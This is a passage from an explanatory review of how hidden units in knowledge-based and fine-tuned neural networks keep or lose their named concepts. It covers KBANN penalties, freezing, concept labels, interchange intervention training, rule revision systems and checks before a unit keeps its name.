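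The other compiled program sorts the letters in its input and then reads off the fifth largest. It was fine-tuned to read off a letter at a different rank. When no training string allowed a shortcut, a learning rate of 0.0001 gave 91.1% accuracy, left the sorting step intact and changed only the reading step. At rates of 0.001 and 0.01, training disrupted the sorting, and accuracy was 28.5% and 52.6%. At 0.1, accuracy was 99.3% even though the sorting was again disrupted, so the model had presumably found another method. How well a concept survives therefore depends on the program as well as the learning rate, since a rate that preserved counting disrupted sorting.

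### Abilities that a model learned for itself

Compiled models have unusually tidy weights, so Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small transformer that had learned to count letters from examples. They fine-tuned it to count b's. After training at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count a's if it had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning and the training strings had the fixed gap.

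Linear probes trained on the output of each layer could still recover the number of a's in most conditions. They failed more often when the learning rate was higher and the model had seen few b's before fine-tuning. The pruning results are stronger evidence because there the network itself used the information to give the right answer.

Another test, reverse fine-tuning, retrained the models on their original task and measured how quickly they recovered. If the model had often counted b's before, it could count a's again within 100 to 1,000 training steps. If it had rarely done so, recovery took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had originally learned to count b's and was learning to count a's. The fast recovery is strong evidence that the old ability had survived. The slower recovery is weaker evidence, since a partly damaged mechanism could also explain its modest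 advantage over the comparison model.

Even training a model to give wrong answers did not erase its ability to count a's. Jain and colleagues rewarded some models for reporting the number of b's when the input asked for a's. Probes could still recover the number of a's, and these models relearned the correct answer about as quickly as the other models.

The same pattern appeared in language models with 91 million parameters that wrote children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, one of the models wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a comparison model that had never trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the comparison model in 31%. The exact figures are uncertain because a separate classifier,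 which was 92% accurate, judged which stories had twists, but most of the fine-tuned models returned to writing twists faster than the comparison model learned to write them.

### What a known starting point makes possible

These results partly support Towell and Shavlik's impression that meanings are usually stable. They also qualify Sutton's argument that training mostly alters the features a network already uses. The counting models used the old counter heavily, but training often left it alone and added a constant near the output, which was a smaller change than rebuilding the counter. When fitting the data required a new feature and the training steps were large, the old feature degraded.

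Unlike the earlier examples, the compiled models also have an independent label for every hidden concept. For example, researchers can count the a's in a string, so they can check an internal counter on as many inputs as they like, before and after training. They can also use the original program to predict what an interchange intervention should do. They can measure P-NET's activations in the same way, but they cannot look up the correct value of "DNA repair" for each tumour, and the unit starts with random weights, so it has no earlier definition to compare with.

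Compiled models are a much easier case than biology, however. Lindner and colleagues recommend success on them as a minimum standard for an interpretability method, since nobody is likely to compile a full language model. Jain and colleagues also started from correct programs and then changed the task, whereas a knowledge-based network keeps its task but starts from partly wrong rules. A wrapper can hide a correct counter without harming it, but adding a wrapper to a faulty minus-10 detector would not fix the detector.

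## Methods that keep units tied to their original concepts

Restricting a named unit's weights is the least demanding way to keep it tied to its concept, because it needs no data beyond the training examples. Restricting the unit's behavior requires labels or a trusted model of the task, but it targets the concept more directly.

### A penalty on leaving the starting weights

Towell and Shavlik experimented with adding this term to the error that training minimises:

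penalty = λ × sum of (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

Here w₀ is the starting value of a weight, w is its current value, and λ sets the trade-off between fitting the examples and staying near the original rules. The table compares KBANN's penalty with a plain squared penalty for λ = 1. The last column gives the slope of KBANN's penalty, which is how strongly it pulls the weight back towards its starting value.

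| Change in one weight | Squared penalty | KBANN penalty | Pull back under KBANN penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.002 |

The two penalties are nearly equal for small changes, but KBANN's levels off and never exceeds 1 per weight. The squared penalty is the same for moving one weight by 4 as for moving sixteen weights by 1. KBANN's penalty is 0.94 for the single large change and 8 for the sixteen smaller ones. A KBANN link starts at either 4 or about 0, so deleting a condition or adding a full-strength one moves one weight by about 4. The total penalty is therefore roughly the number of edited conditions, which suits a theory that is mostly right but wrong in a few places.

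There is little evidence on how well this works. Towell and Shavlik expected it mainly to make trained networks easier to interpret, and they did not use it in any of the experiments in their 1994 article. They say it helped Opitz and Shavlik's work, but elsewhere in the article they cite the same work for a penalty on squared distance, so it is unclear which version helped. In the 1993 experiments, Towell and Shavlik applied a gentle "decay" to all weights to make the networks easier to interpret. Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero, so it removes useless links but also weakens those that came from the rules.

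A small penalty also doesn't guarantee that a unit's concept is unchanged. For the earlier unit B, raising F's weight just enough to make F sufficient by itself adds a penalty of 0.82. Doubling both weights and the bias leaves the rule unchanged but adds a penalty of 1.88 from the weights alone.

Many tiny changes can incur an even smaller penalty. On a perfect match, the net input to the unit for TATAAT is only 2 above its bias, and the unit also has near-zero links from the 51 other positions in the sequence. If the links for the letters at those positions in one particular sequence each fall by 0.04, the net input drops by 2.04 and the unit turns off despite the perfect match. The total penalty for these changes is about 0.08.

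Where the theory lacks a concept, the penalty works against fitting the data. The "employee" unit from the building example could get fifteen of sixteen cases right by raising its weights from "invitation" and "escort" from 0 to 2. Those two changes would add 1.6λ to the loss under KBANN's penalty and 8λ under the squared one, so for the same λ, KBANN's penalty does much less to keep the unit tied to its original concept.

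### Freezing definitions

A designer can also prevent chosen units from changing at all. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that represents a "blot" in backgammon, a lone piece that the opponent can hit. The rules of the game define a blot, so no training data could improve the definition.

The shorthand terms in their splice-junction theory are definitions of this kind. Y, for example, means "C or T", and defining it at each of the 60 positions takes 120 rules. A frozen Y unit takes its input directly from the DNA letters, so training does not change its response to any sequence.

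A frozen unit in a higher layer can still change meaning if the units below it change. For example, the theory calls a stretch "pyrimidine-rich" if at least six of ten positions are Y. If the "pyrimidine-rich" unit stayed frozen while the Y units changed, its meaning would change with theirs. Freezing a unit's incoming links also doesn't keep the unit in use, because training can still weaken its outgoing links.

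Freezing a unit also preserves its mistakes. A frozen TATAAT unit would still reject every region with one letter out of place, the fault that refinement most needed to repair. In the building example, keeping "employee" fixed with no other hidden unit gets thirteen of the sixteen cases right, two fewer than letting it drift. Adding a second hidden unit for visitors removes this loss of accuracy.

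Towell and Shavlik found that, with their largest training set for splice junctions, KBANN's error rate was about two percentage points higher than an ordinary network's. One of their explanations is that the theory kept KBANN from reaching a solution very different from the theory's. This suggests that staying close to a theory can reduce accuracy once data is plentiful, but they didn't isolate the effect of freezing by comparing frozen and trainable versions of the same network.

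### Grouping weights during training

The M-of-N algorithm groups links of similar weight after training. In 1991, Towell and colleagues were working on an algorithm that would do this during training, by periodically rounding each weight to one of a small set of permitted values. They expected this to keep the rules readable throughout training, rather than leaving them to be recovered from the network afterwards. Their paper reports no results for the algorithm.

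In *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik tried a gentler method called soft weight-sharing, which pulls weights towards a few shared values that training also adjusts. Nowlan and Hinton had designed it to improve accuracy on new examples. Craven and Shavlik used it to make rule extraction easier, which let them apply the M-of-N algorithm to networks that had not started from rules. The extracted rules were more accurate on new examples than those of C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees and rules, and were "reasonably comprehensible".

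Those networks had no original concepts to preserve, so the result supports using grouping to make networks easier to read, but not to keep unit names accurate. Suppose weights are rounded to 0, 4 or 8, and F's weight in unit B has drifted from 4. A weight of 5.5 returns to 4, which restores the original rule, but a weight of 7 rises to 8, which makes F sufficient by a wider margin. Rounding reverses small drifts and reinforces large ones, regardless of what B represents.

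### Labels for the hidden concepts

If someone labels examples for an intermediate concept, training can aim at the unit itself:

total error = answer error + μ × concept error

The number μ sets how much the concept labels count. Unlike a weight penalty, the labels affect the bird and square units differently. Training on an ostrich labelled "bird" moves the bird unit away from requiring flight, while training on a rhombus labelled "not a square" helps keep the right-angle requirement in the square unit.

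Labels can also correct a unit that ordinary training hardly changes. Suppose the minus-10 unit has an activation of 0.0025 on a sequence that contains the region. The error signal from the output is multiplied by about 0.0025 when it reaches the unit. With a label and the cross-entropy error, the unit also receives a separate signal of 0.9975 × μ.

In the driving experiments of Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, the network trained on concept labels scored about 21 points higher on concepts than the one trained on the correct actions alone, though it still made many errors. Labelling the promoter theory's four main intermediate concepts in all 106 sequences would take 424 judgements. Many of these would probably need laboratory work, since the published patterns are too unreliable to use for labelling.

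A labelled unit can still carry extra information, as the "striped" score did when it separated tigers from zebras. It can also drift from its original concept on kinds of input the labels don't cover.

### Training on swapped activations

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced interchange intervention training in 2021. This method uses the swap test as a training signal. After each swap, the method trains the network to give the answer that would be right if the unit stood for its concept.

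In the network for red squares, the "square" unit wrongly activates at 0.73 for a rhombus. Suppose the training data contains a blue rhombus without right angles and a red shape with unequal sides, but no red rhombus. The network correctly classifies both shapes as not being red squares. Its output for the blue rhombus is only 0.04, and the error signal at the square unit is about −0.03, so ordinary training barely corrects the unit.

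Copying the square unit's activation from the blue rhombus into the run on the red shape raises the output to 0.72. It should stay at 0, because the rhombus is not a square. The signal passed back through the copied value to the square unit is about −0.56, sixteen times as large as before. The swap therefore reveals the fault even though the data contains no red rhombuses.

The 2021 paper tested the method on three tasks: reading a grid of handwritten digits in which one digit determines which of the others is the answer, following navigation instructions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method outperformed both data augmentation and training on additional related targets on all three tasks. Networks trained with it also matched the intended causal model more closely. According to the paper, the causal model is guaranteed to be a correct abstraction of the network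 if the error on swaps reaches its minimum.

This guarantee covers only a match with the chosen model, which may be wrong. With the original bird rule as the model, the method would train the bird unit to reject ostriches. The original promoter theory recognises no promoters, so training towards it would reinforce the errors that refinement is supposed to remove. The designer therefore needs a correct model of how the concepts combine and a way to find each concept's value on the source input. The researchers had both in their experiments. For promoters, they would need the corrected theory before training, but the network is meant to help find that theory.

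### Revising the rules directly

EITHER edits the written rules directly instead of translating them into weights and back, so a reader can compare the old and new versions without relying on an extraction algorithm. Mahoney and Mooney (1993) describe its method in *Combining Connectionist and Symbolic Learning to Refine Certainty-Factor Rule Bases*. If the rules wrongly accept a negative example, EITHER removes a rule or adds a condition to one. If they wrongly reject a positive example, it adds a rule or deletes a condition. It keeps these edits as small as it can while making the rules fit all the training examples.

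On the promoter problem, Towell and Shavlik found that KBANN's error rate was consistently at least five percentage points lower than that of EITHER, which edits rules directly. They attribute part of the gap to backpropagation, which did better on this data than EITHER's decision-tree method. EITHER also couldn't handle rules with negated conditions, so it couldn't use the splice-junction theory.

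Small, visible edits also failed to keep concepts tied to their original meanings. In the run that Donoho and Rendell examined, EITHER's revised definition of "minus-35" had become equivalent to "promoter", so the rule was fully readable but had the wrong name.

Some evidence suggests that edited rules can be useful for more than classifying examples. Mooney and Shavlik describe ASSERT, a tutoring system that started with correct rules for a task and revised them until they reproduced a student's mistakes, so the edits served as a model of what the student had misunderstood. In a trial with 100 students on C++ programming, those who received feedback based on these models did significantly better on a later test than those who received only basic instruction. Some of the benefit may have come from getting any feedback, but the content of the edits mattered here, and measuring how well the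 rules predicted students' answers would not have tested that.

Mahoney and Mooney's own system, RAPTURE, combines direct reading with gradual training. Each of its rules has a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly the condition supports or counts against the conclusion. If A supports D at 0.8 and B supports D at 0.5, and both are true, the certainty of D is

0.8 + 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9

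In RAPTURE, several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. When a rule requires several conditions together, RAPTURE uses the certainty of the least certain one.

In RAPTURE, the certainty factors are also the network's weights. A modified backpropagation adjusts them, and if the network still misclassifies some training examples, the system adds informative features and deletes weak links before training again. The trained network doesn't have to be translated back into rules. KBANN's extraction, by contrast, drops links with low weights, so its rules may not be equivalent to the network. Mahoney and Mooney tested RAPTURE on promoters, soybean diseases and bacterial infections. It was generally more accurate than KBANN and EITHER with fewer training examples, so a network that can be read exactly doesn't have to be less accurate. Its revised promoter rules were also simpler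 than theirs.

It still doesn't determine the intermediate concepts. Suppose A supports C at 0.8 and C supports D at 0.5, with no other rules. If A is true, D's certainty is 0.4, and it would still be 0.4 if the two values were swapped. A doctor would read the two versions as quite different statements about how well a symptom indicates an infection, but both fit the labels for D equally well.

### Learned concepts without names

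*Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention* (Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeTheR, which edits a logical formula and can also insert a small neural network as a new condition. In the paper's example, a program has to search a collection of photographs for birds and fish photographed by Alice or Bob, leaving out any of Alice's animals that can fly. An expert's formula identifies birds by their hollow bones and fish by their gills, so it misses penguins. No recorded feature can correct this error, but the images might, since a network inserted beside "hollow bones" could learn to recognise wings.

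To find where a change could help, NeTheR forces each part of the formula to be true or false and records which examples would get a different answer. A new network trains on the examples that its position can affect. Training a network for every position would take too long, so NeTheR works out the best and worst scores the revised formula could reach, estimates the likely result from earlier insertions, and compares the expected gain with the uncertainty.

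Suppose the best score is 0.90, the worst is 0.60, and networks have typically scored four-fifths of the way from the worst to the best. The expected score is then 0.84. If the best edit without a network scores 0.80, the expected gain is 0.04. With an uncertainty of 0.12, the ratio of gain to uncertainty is 0.33. NeTheR chooses the position with the highest ratio. If that ratio is negative, it makes an ordinary edit or no change.

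Once a network is in place, NeTheR freezes it. Bocklandt and colleagues compared this with retraining all the inserted networks together after each change. Joint training took much longer and did not improve classification on their data sets, probably because later edits could still correct the formula around the frozen concepts. NeTheR generally did better than competing methods across the revision tasks.

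The original conditions, such as "hollow bones", keep their meanings because they refer to recorded features. The inserted networks have no such fixed reference, and the paper states that NeTheR "does not aim to preserve semantic interpretability of every concept". A network meant to recognize penguins learns only to separate the missed positive examples from the negative ones, so if most of the penguin photographs had snow in them, it could learn to detect snow. Leaving the network unnamed avoids a false label, but the revised theory then contains a condition that nobody can yet put into words. An expert who had given the name "bird" to the part of the formula containing "hollow bones" would also have to reconsider that name after the insertion.

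### Formulas that can be read exactly

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* aims for networks in which every unit is a logical operation. The paper uses weights of −1, 0 or 1. Each unit adds its bias to the weighted sum of its inputs and limits the result to the range 0 to 1. With two inputs x and y, both weighted 1, and a bias of −1, the unit computes max(0, x + y − 1). This is "and" in Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. With a bias of 0, the unit computes min(1, x + y), which is "or".

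Ordinary training changes weights gradually, so the hard part is getting them to end up as whole numbers. The paper compares three training methods, with ten runs of each on six data sets. The first, which uses information about the curvature of the error, reached whole numbers in all ten runs on the third MONKS problem but in none on a breast cancer data set. The other two always reach them. One computes with rounded weights while adjusting unrounded copies, and the other adds penalties that push each weight to −1, 0 or 1. A unit can have whole-number weights and still not match a single logical operation, in which case the extraction procedure uses the closest formula it can find. According to the paper, only one formula in all these experiments was exact throughout.

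The three methods greatly reduced accuracy. On the heart disease test set, they averaged between 57% and 61%, while classifying every patient as healthy would have scored 61%.

The one formula that described its network exactly came from the third MONKS problem and classified 97.2% of the test figures correctly. It seems to mean that a figure is a monk if it has neither an octagonal body nor a blue jacket. The paper attributes the remaining 2.8% to errors deliberately added to the data. But in the standard definition of the problem, a figure with a green jacket and a sword is also a monk, whatever its body shape. The formula leaves out this rule and so misclassifies 12 of the 432 test figures, which is 2.8%.

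A formula for heart disease shows the problem with naming hidden units. It came from a single run that reached 85% accuracy, much better than the averages. One hidden unit combines a high maximum heart rate, no blocked vessels and the absence of a particular category of chest pain, which the paper describes as indicators of "adequate cardiac reserve". The network started from random weights, so a person added this description after training, by reading the formula. The weights show exactly which measurements enter the unit. But neither an exact reading of the formula nor an accurate final diagnosis can establish that these measurements together measure cardiac reserve, which is a medical question.

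Starting such a network from a domain theory would not ensure that its hidden units keep matching their names either. If the "square" unit lost its condition on angles, a reader who knows what a square is could see the loss in the formula, but no reader has an equally reliable definition of the minus-10 region.

### Checks before a rule keeps its name

Whichever method produced the rules, someone can check that the units still match their names before relying on those names. The check requires a copy of the network from before training. Running both versions on the same inputs shows how often each named unit has switched from on to off or the reverse. Reviewers can then start with the units that changed most, which provides the kind of flag that Towell and Shavlik wanted. The inputs should include cases from outside the training data, since a drifted unit may behave normally on the examples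 it was trained on.

A large change in a unit warrants inspection but does not establish a shift, because a much improved unit will also have changed. A shift can also produce only a small change if the inputs that reveal it are rare. Comparing the original rule with the extracted one identifies those inputs directly. For unit B, the two rules disagree exactly when F is true and G is false.

The cases worth labelling are those where the extracted rule and the original rule disagree. If they make up one input in a hundred, a hundred random inputs would include only about one, so it is more efficient to select them directly. If the extracted rule is right on thirty selected cases, it is unlikely to be wrong on more than a tenth of all such cases, because a rule that was wrong on a tenth of them would get all thirty right only about 4% of the time. The thirty cases need to be varied, and the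 labels must describe the hidden concept, not the final answer. For a minus-10 pattern, the cases would be sequences that the extracted rule accepts and the published pattern rejects, and the labels would come from laboratory evidence on whether each sequence works as a minus-10 region.

A unit that passes should then be tested with swaps that use labelled source inputs. These swaps identify units like "conformation", which may still detect its concept after the network has stopped using it. Such a unit's definition can keep its name.

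If a unit fails, the reviewer can look for an accurate name. "Four equal sides" is accurate for the drifted square unit, but every rule that uses the unit then has to be rechecked, because the new name can make the rule false. If there is no accurate name, a neutral label is safest, like those Towell and colleagues gave the units they added to the splice-junction network. A failed TATAAT unit could become "pattern at −13 to −8". A rule that uses it would still help to recognise promoters, and a biologist reading the rule would know that nobody had yet confirmed what the pattern was.
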